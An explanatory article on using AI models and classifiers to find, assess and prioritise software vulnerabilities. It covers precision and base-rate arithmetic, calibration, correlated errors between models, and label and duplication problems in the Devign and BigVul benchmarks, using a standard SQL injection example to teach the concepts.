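# Using AI to find and assess software vulnerabilities during development, and the risks of relying on its verdicts

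## Software vulnerabilities, how they are handled, and the case for finding them early

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security, for instance to read or alter private data or stop the program from working. Developers now use AI models to look for vulnerabilities in code, often within minutes of writing it, and to estimate how serious each flaw is and propose repairs. The models also raise false alarms, miss real flaws and misjudge how serious flaws are. How far a team should rely on a model's verdict depends on which question the model was answering and how much the team gains from an early answer. Early answers do help, though not quite in the way software engineers usually expect.

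### One flaw, four tasks

Take an online shop where a customer types a name into a box and the program looks up that customer's orders. A developer writes the lookup by gluing the typed text into a database query:

`query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

This works for the name Smith, but a visitor can instead type `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the name early, the database treats the rest as part of the command, and because 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A small change prevents it. The developer keeps the command fixed and passes the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data.

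Handling a software vulnerability involves four steps, which *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (Le, Chen and Babar, 2021) orders as discovery (here called detection), assessment, prioritisation and remediation.

Detection is the task of deciding whether code contains a vulnerability. A tool or a reviewer produces a finding, which is a suspicion that nobody has checked yet. It becomes a confirmed finding when someone produces an input that works, like the one above, or when an expert checks the code and agrees. For the shop's query that takes a minute. Other flaws take much longer, partly because the checker has to decide both whether the code is wrong and whether anyone could exploit the error. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, separates these two questions in *High volume AI vulnerability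 reports* (2026). He considers AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context.

The next step is to assess how serious the vulnerability is. A security engineer usually asks what an attacker could do, from where, and with how much effort. Anyone on the internet can use the shop's search box, and the flaw in it exposes every order, so it is very serious. The same line of code would matter much less in a script that only an administrator can run, on a private network. Much of the research on automating assessment has used the reports that experts publish about known vulnerabilities. However, Le (2022), in *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches*, found that 97% of the reports in earlier studies were not yet available when developers fixed the flaw. A tool meant to help during development therefore has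 to work from the code itself.

Prioritisation means deciding what to fix first. That depends on what else is in the queue and who is free, as well as on the flaw itself, so the decision belongs to whoever controls the team's time. Le and colleagues give SQL injection as an example of a flaw that will probably need an urgent plan, since attackers know it well and can exploit it easily. Finally, remediation is everything that removes the vulnerability or its danger: writing the patch, checking it, releasing it and getting it installed. The shop can finish in an afternoon because it runs its own server, but a company whose customers run the software on their own machines has to wait for each of them to update.

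People often use "triage" to mean the middle of this process, when someone decides whether a finding is real, whether it matters and who should deal with it. The four tasks are worth separating because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. A model can spot the bad query, give it the wrong severity, and then propose a patch for only one of the three places where the developer used the same pattern.

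### Identifiers and measures

Three public schemes are used to identify, classify and score vulnerabilities. A CVE is the identifier that a disclosed vulnerability receives, such as CVE-2016-3674 for a flaw in an XML library called xstream. The shop's flaw would probably never get a CVE, because it is in private code. CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness, in which SQL injection is number 89. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, produces a severity score from 0 to 10 based on judgements such as whether the attacker needs a login, whether the attack can come over the network, and how much data leaks. The US government's National Vulnerability Database collects CVE records and their scores.

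Simple ratios measure how well a detection tool performs. Suppose a program has 2,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a tool reports 50 findings, each in a different function, of which 10 are real.

- Precision is the share of findings that are real: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The false discovery rate is the share that are false, which is one minus precision: 80%. Each of those 40 findings is a false positive.
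- Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that the tool reported: 10 of 20, or 50%. The other 10 are missed vulnerabilities.
- The base rate is the share of the examined pieces of code that are in fact vulnerable: 20 of 2,000, or 1%.

Outside a test, recall is harder to measure than precision. A team can check 50 findings and work out the tool's precision, but it has no list of the flaws the tool missed.

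### Ways of finding flaws

The oldest way to find vulnerabilities is to have another person read the code. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that peer review catches between 31% and 93% of defects across studies, with a median of around 60%. These figures cover all defects, not only security flaws.

Static analysis means examining code without running it, traditionally with hand-written rules. A rule for the shop might flag any path by which a visitor's text reaches a database query without passing through a safe function. Such rules are not affected by fatigue, as reviewers are, but they often flag harmless code. Esposito (2025), in *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos*, says these frequent false positives led researchers to turn to machine learning as a complement.

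Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for crashes. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so there is little doubt that something is wrong. But SQL injection need not cause a crash. The shop's program would return the orders and keep running, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would miss the flaw. Boehm and Basili made the more general point that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defect.

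AI tools come in three kinds. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled code. Given the shop's lookup function, it returns "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", usually with a score but no reason. A large language model (LLM) is a general model trained on text and code that answers prompts. A developer can paste in the function, ask for flaws, and get back an explanation and perhaps a corrected query. With only the pasted code, the model cannot determine whether another file has already cleaned the name. An agent is an LLM that works in steps with tools. It can search the repository to find where the name comes from. It can also confirm a finding by starting the shop on a test machine, submitting the hostile input and checking whether the orders come back.

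Projects tend to use the new tools alongside their older ones. curl's developers have added AI analysers and AI review bots to their human reviews, code audits, strict compiler settings and round-the-clock fuzzing. According to Stenberg, the AI tools improve on the older ones because they can work on code that does not build and code for any platform, look into the outside libraries that a program depends on, take comments into account, and write test cases that reproduce a flaw.

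### Where in development a tool can run

A developer writes code in an editor, saves a set of changes to the project's history (a commit), and then asks colleagues to accept those changes into the shared code (a merge request). Later the team builds a release. A tool that looks for vulnerabilities can run at any of these points.

| Point | What the tool can examine | Who gets the finding |
|---|---|---|
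| Editor | The open file, perhaps its neighbours | The author, while typing |
| Commit | The change and the code around it | The author, minutes later |
| Merge request | The whole change, with the repository as context | The author and a reviewer |
| Before release | The complete program, built and running | A security or release team |

Further down the table, the tool has more information, and the person who receives the finding tends to know the code less well. An editor plug-in has all the code it needs if the shop's `name` comes straight from the web form in the same function, but a tool needs the repository if `name` passes through three other files first.

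Vulnerabilities are easier to fix soon after the code is written. On the day of the commit, the author remembers why a query looks as it does, no other code relies on it, and no customer has used it. A year later, an export page and a monthly report may both call the function containing that query, and the author may have left. Late findings are also easier to miss. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), which covers faults in general and not only security flaws, describes how alerts usually reached engineers as tasks once a change was in the stable code. One engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and an important one could get lost among the noisy ones.

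### How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Many vulnerabilities last for years when left to ordinary methods. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest measurement, covering about 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and OpenSSL. For most flaws, nobody has recorded which commit introduced them, so the researchers estimated the date from the commit that fixed each flaw. They looked up when earlier commits had last changed the affected lines and averaged those dates, giving more weight to commits that accounted for more of the lines. When tested on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known, the method overstated lifetimes by 117 days on average, and its errors varied so widely (a standard deviation of more than 900 days) that only averages over many flaws are meaningful.

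The mean lifetime came out at 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median at 1,078. Projects differed widely: 758 days on average in Chromium, the code base behind Google's Chrome browser, and 2,602 in OpenSSL. The lifetimes follow an exponential curve quite closely,

f(x) = (1/1501) · e^(−x/1501),

where x is the age in days at which developers fixed the flaw. By this curve about 22% of the flaws were gone within a year and half within 1,041 days. An exponential curve also implies a constant rate of removal. Among the flaws that did eventually surface, one that had already survived five years was no likelier to go in the next month than one from the week before.

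In *DeepCVA*, Le, Hin and colleagues (2021) instead measured the time from the commit that added a flaw to when it was reported in the National Vulnerability Database, and found an average of 1,165 days. The xstream flaw, one of their examples, took 1,439 days to be reported and 1,469 to be fixed, so there was no report to act on until the last month before the fix.

These figures cover only flaws that entered the repository, were discovered and received a public record. They exclude mistakes that reviewers caught early and flaws that are still hidden. They therefore do not give the lifetime of a typical vulnerability, but they show that the checks in use up to about 2020 let a great many through. AI tools have since begun to find the flaws those checks missed. Stenberg points out in his talk that "these bugs already existed" and lists a wave of fixes from the spring of 2026, including 271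 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone.

The record of fuzzing gives reason not to assume that a powerful new tool will shorten the lifetimes of vulnerabilities. Modern fuzzers came into wide use in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of fixed memory errors in Linux, the kind of flaw fuzzers usually find, to jump as old flaws surfaced and then to fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. They saw neither change. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in their verified data were in USB drivers and about 5,000 days old, and a fuzzer found them years after fuzzing of that part of the kernel had begun. Part of the explanation may be that flaws caught by fuzzers before a release often get no CVE and so are not counted. Another may be that searching a large program is never finished, because each improved tool finds old flaws that the last one could not reach.

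### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

The best-known argument for early detection is that it saves money. Boehm and Basili opened their list with the claim that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design. The word "often" was their own addition, and they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Nobody could have found the shop's bad query during requirements or design, because it did not exist until a developer wrote it. Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't show how much a scan at the merge request saves over a scan before release.

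A more exact-looking version gives the cost as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. The textbook author Roger Pressman credited these figures to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who has spent years checking the evidence for such claims, looked for the study. According to the notes titled *Rubric*, the search turned up a set of course notes from 1981. The institute was a training programme for IBM's staff, not a research body, and any project data behind the ratios would date from 1981 at the latest, possibly from as early as 1967. *Rubric* reports that a 2007 book on security metrics still cites the course notes, as a "monograph".

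Another widely copied chart has a similar history. According to the essay *Diseased disciplines*, later writers reversed the chart's meaning, and its author had admitted in an earlier article that the study behind it "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects".

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in project records. They first reviewed the literature, where nearly every citation led back to one book, Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), and its data on large systems of the 1970s. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one had real project data and several were invented examples. Some testimony does support the effect, since participants from Toshiba and IBM at workshops with industry experts reported ratios of 1 to 137 and 1 to 117 for large projects. However,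 they did not supply the raw numbers, so nobody can check the ratios.

The researchers then took 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, with logs of more than 47,000 defects. For each defect they knew the phase in which a developer had introduced it and the phase in which someone had removed it. They estimated the cost of a fix by dividing the working time of each removal session by the number of defects it dealt with. These are the median times for mistakes made while coding:

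| Where the team removed the defect | Median minutes per defect |
|---|---|
| Code review | 10 |
| Unit test | 12 |
| Integration test | 14 |
| System test | 13 |
| Acceptance test | 16 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The slowest tenth of fixes showed the same pattern, taking at least 35 minutes in code review and at least 60 in acceptance testing. If anything, the estimation method overstates the time late fixes take, because when a long test run finds two defects, it counts all the run's hours toward those two. Even so, the largest increase in the medians was threefold.

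There are good reasons not to generalize too far from this result. Every project used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with heavy logging and regular reviews. The defects were of all kinds, and about a quarter were in documentation. The median project lasted 61 days, so a "late" defect was typically some weeks old, whereas the median vulnerability in the open-source study was close to three years old. The records also end before deployment, so they include no fixes to software that customers already had. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older literature reported 40-fold and even 100-fold increases before delivery, which should have been visible here. The absence of such increases refutes the classic curve before delivery, but the data do not measure what happens after release.

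Other data do show that defects take longer to fix when found later, but the increase is gradual. Derek Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, plotted some 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery. A defect found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later. Jones adds that looking for mistakes early also costs money, and that some coding mistakes only become apparent when the parts of a system are combined.

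The kind of mistake probably matters more than its age. "I ****ing hate Science" (2021), from the newsletter Computer Things, reviews this literature and tentatively concludes that some late-found bugs do cost more to fix, mostly design mistakes. On that view, the shop's query is cheap to correct whenever someone finds it, but a failure to decide which employees may see which orders would be much harder to correct in the shop's third year.

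The evidence suggests that fixing an ordinary coding mistake late, but before release, costs between the same and a couple of times as much as fixing it early. After release the cost changes, because remediation also includes publishing an advisory and releasing a new version that every user has to install, but no reliable ratio exists. The limited evidence suggests that writing the patch is the smaller part of the work. At curl, according to Stenberg, assessing a single report takes hours to days, and the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw.

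### Cheaper is one claim, safer is another

Finding vulnerabilities early also reduces exposure to attack, and this benefit does not depend on any of these ratios. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a vulnerability's life as a series of events: a developer introduces it, someone finds it, the public learns of it, a patch appears, and the last affected machine installs the patch. An attacker can exploit it at any time between the first event and the last. If the shop's developer corrects the query before the page goes live, no customer's orders are ever at risk, even if the same correction would have taken just as long two years later. If the flaw is found after release, customers remain at risk until the patch is written and installed, and during that time more people know about the flaw.

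The value of finding a vulnerability early depends on whether the tool is right and whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first, which varies enormously between pieces of software. Based on the medians reported by Menzies and colleagues, catching a coding mistake at review instead of at acceptance testing saves six minutes. A single false alarm that takes a developer ten minutes to dismiss outweighs that saving. A team that interrupts its developers at every commit is unlikely to recover the time through faster fixes, so it has to justify the interruptions by the vulnerabilities that would otherwise have reached users.

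## What arithmetic and theory say about acting on a model's verdict

A tool that wrongly flags only one in twenty safe functions can still be wrong about more than nine in ten of the functions it flags. Safe functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a team uses a tool to scan a program with 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, so the base rate, p, is 0.5%. The tool's recall, r, is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe functions that it flags. (The false discovery rate is the share of flagged functions that are safe.) If f is 5%, the tool also flags about 498 of the 9,950 safe functions.

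As a share of all functions, pr are vulnerable and flagged, and (1 − p)f are safe and flagged. So

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Here that is 40 out of 538, or about 7%. A tool with the same recall and a tenth of the false-positive rate does much better:

| | f = 5% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 498 | 50 |
| Precision | 7% | 44% |
| Triage at 30 minutes per finding | 269 hours | 45 hours |
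| Triage per vulnerability found | 6.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

The 30 minutes is an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. It scanned one of its own applications, which has 1.8 million lines of code, with an AI model and got 3,560 findings for $315 in fees. Stenberg quotes the company's estimate that reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, or about $36 per finding. Contrast has an interest in making plain AI scanning look expensive, but half an hour may well be too low, given that curl's developers spend hours or days on each report.

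The false-positive rate matters more here than recall. If the tool with a 5% false-positive rate found all 50 vulnerabilities, its precision would rise only from 7% to 9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for systems that watch computer logs for break-ins, assuming that 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Nobody had yet tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but Axelsson read studies of industrial control rooms as suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

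A tool's precision also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on static analysis, gives the example of a tool with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, whose precision falls from 82% to 33% when the vulnerable share of the code falls from a half to a tenth. Many test sets are half vulnerable, so the precision tools achieve on them is a poor guide to their precision on ordinary code. The detector in *ObliVul* (2026), for example, had a precision of 68% on 422 pairs of functions, each pair showing a function before and after a security fix. It flagged 87% of the vulnerable versions and 40% of the fixed ones. If only 0.5% of functions were vulnerable, those rates would give a precision of about 1%. That estimate is probably too low, because newly fixed functions are among the hardest safe functions to recognise. But even if the false-positive rate were 4%,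 with the same recall and share of vulnerable functions, precision would be only 10%.

A team can raise the base rate by filtering the code before the model sees it. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) describes a queue of reports that an earlier analysis produced for Node.js packages. Of those reports, 56% were exploitable. A model with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have 95% precision on that queue, provided it kept those rates on cases that are likely to be harder.

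### What a "clean" verdict is worth

With f at 5%, the tool leaves about 9,462 functions unflagged, of which 10 are vulnerable. So about 99.9% of the unflagged functions are safe. This is weaker evidence that the program is in good shape than it sounds, because most of the 99.9% comes from the base rate: 99.5% of the functions were safe before the scan. The scan still made a real improvement, cutting the chance that an unflagged function is vulnerable from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950.

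The formula for the share of unflagged functions that are safe shows why:

(1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − r)).

When p is tiny, the term containing the recall hardly affects the result. A tool that found only 10 of the 50 vulnerabilities would still score 99.6%. Axelsson noticed that for intrusion alarms, too, the value stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model looks at 100 pieces of code, one of them vulnerable, and calls them all secure. The model is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses the only vulnerability.

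The 99.9% figure applies to one unflagged function picked at random. A team about to release the program needs to consider all the unflagged functions together, and these still contain 10 vulnerabilities, any one of which may be enough for an attacker. If the missed vulnerabilities are scattered at random, a merge request with 100 unflagged functions has about a one in ten chance of containing at least one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% saves a lot of triage, but the tool still misses the same 10 vulnerabilities.

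### When a finding is worth checking

A precision of 7% does not make the findings worthless. Checking one pays when

q × L > C,

where q is the probability that the finding is real, L is the loss that the check would avoid, and C is the cost of the check. L can be small even for a nasty flaw, for instance if the code will never ship or if a later test would catch the problem anyway. At $36 per check, a 7% chance of a real vulnerability justifies the work if missing it would cost more than about $480. If each check takes an engineer a full day at the same hourly rate, the loss has to exceed about $7,700.

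Many vulnerabilities would meet either threshold, so a team probably won't have time to check every finding worth checking. In 40 hours, it could check 80 of the 538 findings. If it chose them at random, it should expect to find about 6 of the 40 real vulnerabilities.

The rule can also be stated as a threshold, where a team should check if q is greater than C/L. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which covers alerts sent to analysts who monitor a company's systems for attacks, sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. The two thresholds are equal if the cost of a miss is L minus the C saved by not checking. The paper assumes that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so its threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A team using that threshold would ignore every finding from the tool with 7% precision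 and check every finding from the tool with 44%. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 1% and the team should check both sets.

### Why the scores need calibrating

So far q has been the same for every finding. Many tools attach a score to each one. The score can be used as q only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of findings with a score of 0.8 are real, and likewise for every other score.

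Raw scores can be very inaccurate. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a model's average stated probability was 0.35 and the true rate was 0.005. A team that used those scores as q would, on average, overvalue each check by a factor of 70.

Models are also overconfident about code they wrote themselves. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three LLMs write code for 100 security-sensitive tasks and then state how likely it was to be secure. In 34% of all the samples from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, the code was insecure but the model had given at least a 0.8 probability that it was secure. Some of this measured overconfidence arises because the researchers counted code that failed ordinary functional tests as insecure, though they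 had told the models to assume that it passed them.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores using a single number fitted on cases with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.466 to 0.081 for one model, Laya. But *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of LLMs as content moderators, points out that temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged. A model that gives harmless code higher scores than vulnerable code will therefore still do so after scaling.

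Calibration also depends on the base rate. The scores in *ObliVul* matched the true proportions fairly well on a test set in which half the functions were vulnerable. If a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on such a test set, then in a program where one function in 200 is vulnerable, those odds shrink by a factor of 199 and the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%. A team therefore has to calibrate on findings from code like its own.

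### Different actions need different thresholds

A team needs only a useful order to decide which findings to read first. The small model that De Wachter and colleagues tested was poor at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was still somewhat useful for ordering a queue, since on 75 known vulnerabilities it placed the flawed function among the first 25 candidates 1.4 times as often as a random ordering did. The researchers advise that "scores must rank, not decide".

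To justify closing a finding without reading it, a team needs a numerical probability that the finding is real, and that probability must be very low. If a missed vulnerability would cost $20,000 and a check costs $36, the team should close findings without reading them only when they have less than a 0.2% chance of being real.

Blocking a merge needs its own threshold, because a wrong block delays the author and anyone waiting for the change. Its benefit is also smaller than L if someone would check the finding before release anyway. If B is the cost of a wrong block and D is the extra loss from letting vulnerable code in before that check, blocking pays when q is greater than B/(B + D). If B is $500 and D is $1,000, the threshold is one third. With these invented but plausible figures, a finding with a 44% chance of being real should block the merge, but one with a 7% chance should only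 be checked.

### Questions that no tool can always answer

However good models become, no tool can be right about every possible program. This follows from a theorem in Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Applied to software, the theorem means that no procedure can correctly answer, for all programs, a question about what a program does, rather than how its text looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

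Suppose a perfect detector could determine whether any given program leaks the shop's orders to strangers. Take a program X that has no access to the orders, and write a new program that runs X and, once X finishes, publishes the orders. The new program leaks the orders only if X finishes. We could therefore use the detector to determine whether any program X finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

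Tools therefore have to approximate, as Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis* (2024). A static analyser can be built to err only towards false alarms. It considers every way the program could run, including some that never happen, so it can guarantee that a certain kind of flaw is absent. Testing can reveal a flaw but cannot show that none is left. An LLM reading code offers no guarantee either way, since it can miss real flaws and report false ones. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often a tool errs, though, and a tool could in principle be right about every function that a particular team ever writes.

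Missing information is a more everyday limit. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides by a number called `num_splits`. If another part of the program passes it zero, the function crashes, which is the vulnerability CVE-2021-29599. If every caller checks for zero first, the function is harmless. Its text is identical in both cases, so a tool that sees only the function must give the same verdict and be wrong in one of them. Even a more capable model would have this problem unless it could see the callers. Risse and colleagues found that, in the datasets researchers use most, whether a function is vulnerable normally depends on code outside it.

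One response is to report the suspicion with its condition, for example that a function is vulnerable if `num_splits` can be zero. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a system that does this by inferring what the developer assumed and then looking for a way to violate it. The paper measures "overhead", the average number of findings someone has to examine to confirm one known vulnerability. In the worked example, that number is about 13 when f is 5% and about 2 when f is 0.5%.

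### What a second checker adds

If one model misses 20% of vulnerabilities, a team could try to catch more by adding a second model that also misses 20%. If the models' errors are independent, both miss the same vulnerability 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which is 2 of the 50. If they make exactly the same errors, the team pays for a second scan and still misses 10.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. For two checkers that each miss 20%, it reduces to

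share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The researchers measured such correlations for 15 open-weight models judging true and false statements. Using one method of reading a verdict from a model's internal state, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If those values held for code, the pair would miss about 5 of the 50 vulnerabilities in the same-family case and 4 in the other. Choosing a model from a different developer would help, but not by much. In the study itself, the rate at which both models accepted a false statement barely moved: it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another method of reading the verdict it was slightly higher across families.

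Adding more models runs into the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLMs was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item in the whole test. More accurate models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. None of these studies tested models on vulnerabilities, so the exact figures may not apply there, but the studies give little reason to assume that models' errors are independent.

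Independence matters just as much when two tools agree that something is wrong. If both tools in the example have a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, they both flag 32 of the vulnerable functions and only about 25 of the safe ones. Precision among the functions that both flag is then 56%, up from 7% for one tool alone. If their errors are identical, it is still 7%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) makes the general point that there is no single correct way to combine two probabilities, because the answer depends on how the sources are related. The team also has to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses. With independent tools, acting only when both flag a function lowers recall to 64%, while acting when either does raises it to 96% but produces about 970 false alarms.

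Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite separately. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. A team could do the same by asking each model whether a visitor's text can reach a query and, in a separate prompt, whether it cannot. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

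### The values that theory leaves open

None of this gives the values of p, r and f for a given tool and program. Trials on whole projects measure false discovery rates, and triaging a tool's findings also gives a good estimate of f, since nearly all the functions are safe. But triage cannot determine p and r separately. Forty confirmed vulnerabilities in 10,000 functions could mean that the program had 50 and the tool found 80% of them, leaving 10, or that it had 400 and the tool found 10%, leaving 360.

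A second tool can help estimate how many vulnerabilities remain unfound if the two tools' errors are independent. If each tool finds 40 vulnerabilities and 32 are the same, then each found 80% of what the other did, which suggests a total of 50. But if the tools share their blind spots, they will find the same 40, and the calculation will suggest that none are left. Gorbett and colleagues note that methods that estimate error rates from agreement usually assume independent errors, so they fail in this case. Running a tool on code with known vulnerabilities is a more dependable way to measure its recall.

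## Benchmark tests of classifiers trained to recognise vulnerable code

Most researchers who test tools on known vulnerabilities take their examples from the histories of open-source projects, where a commit that fixed a vulnerability shows the function before and after the repair. Classifiers trained on such data scored well in early tests, but their scores fell sharply once researchers cleaned the data and made the tests stricter. General-purpose LLMs do not need this training, but the ones researchers tested in 2026 still did poorly at telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

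### How a classifier learns from old fixes

Suppose the developer of the online shop replaces the glued-together query with a safe one and commits the change with the message "fix SQL injection". Someone building a dataset can find this commit by searching commit messages for security words, or by following the link from a CVE record to its patch. They save the lookup function as it was before the commit and label it vulnerable. The repaired version and any functions the commit didn't change can serve as safe examples. A few thousand commits give a large training set without anyone having to read the code.

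BigVul is one of the two datasets that researchers have used most. Its builders followed patch links from a public CVE database and labelled every function that a patch changed as vulnerable and the other functions in the same files as safe. The dataset contains about 188,600 C and C++ functions, 6% of them labelled vulnerable.

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) put more human effort into the other popular dataset, *Devign*. They searched the commit messages of four C projects, including the Linux kernel, for security-related words. Four security specialists then spent about 600 hours deciding which of the 48,687 matching commits fixed a vulnerability. The dataset uses functions from just before those fixes as vulnerable examples and functions from just before the other commits as safe ones. The public part has about 27,300 functions from two of the projects, and 46% of them are labelled vulnerable.

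A classifier works on numbers, so the next step is to encode each function. One way is to split the text into tokens, short pieces such as `query` or `=`, and turn each into a list of numbers. LineVul, a classifier from 2022, does this using CodeBERT, a model already trained on a large amount of code. Devign, another classifier, turns the function into a graph whose nodes are pieces of the code. An edge connects two pieces if one contains the other, one can run straight after the other, both use the same variable, or they are side by side in the text. In the shop's function, an edge would link the `name` that comes in to the query that uses it. Devign passes information along the edges several times so that each node's numbers reflect its neighbours, then combines the nodes into one probability that the function is vulnerable.

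During training, a program compares this probability with the label, adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process over the whole training set. Researchers usually train on 80% of the functions, use 10% to decide when to stop training, and test on the remaining 10%. The classifier learns whatever patterns separate the two labels, including ones unrelated to security, because no one gives it a definition of a vulnerability.

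### High scores, and how to read them

Zhou and colleagues reported that Devign beat earlier methods by an average of 10.5% in accuracy and 8.7% in F1, and that it reached 74% accuracy on code from 40 recent CVEs. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi chose LineVul for their experiments in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) because it had outperformed all earlier classifiers. According to a survey by Risse and colleagues, the best published F1 on BigVul was 96% by 2024.

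F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A tool with 100% recall and 10% precision gets an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%. A model that labels every function safe gets an F1 of zero, even if its accuracy is high because most functions are safe.

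F1 depends heavily on the base rate of vulnerable code, because precision does. A tool with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 86% on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable, but only 14% in a program where one function in 200 is vulnerable. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, even when false alarms and missed flaws do the team different amounts of harm.

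### Wrong labels and leaked answers

An early paper by Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues, subtitled *Are We There Yet?*, cast doubt on the high scores by showing that classifiers exploit regularities in the data (recounted in Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*). Liu and Gao (2026) review earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* and report that such detectors have repeatedly done far worse under realistic conditions than on their original benchmarks.

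Part of the problem is that many labels are wrong. Fixing a buffer overflow may mean adding a size parameter to one function and then changing every function that calls it. BigVul's rule labels all of these functions vulnerable. Some commits also tidy spacing or comments in unrelated functions, and some that mention security do not fix a vulnerability.

Four teams have checked samples of functions labelled vulnerable. Besides Croft and colleagues and Risse and colleagues, they are Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, who took their BigVul figure from an earlier check. These are the shares of "vulnerable" labels that each team accepted:

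| Source of the estimate | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | at most 80% | 54% |
| Risse and Böhme | 68% | not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | 47% | 39% |
| Ding and colleagues | 24% | 25% |

The estimates for Devign range from 24% to 80%, probably because the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues asked only whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw. Ding and colleagues rejected a function if its flaw was spread over several functions. Such different totals from experts who could see the patch show how loosely the field had defined a "vulnerable function". By any of these standards, a classifier trained on Devign or BigVul learned from many mislabelled examples.

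The same function can also appear in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier can score well by remembering it. Croft and colleagues found that between 17% and 99% of the entries in some datasets were duplicates. After they removed the duplicates, LineVul's performance fell by up to 82%. Ding and colleagues counted only copies that were identical apart from spacing, and found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set. The figure for Devign was 0.6%, so duplication cannot explain the scores on that dataset.

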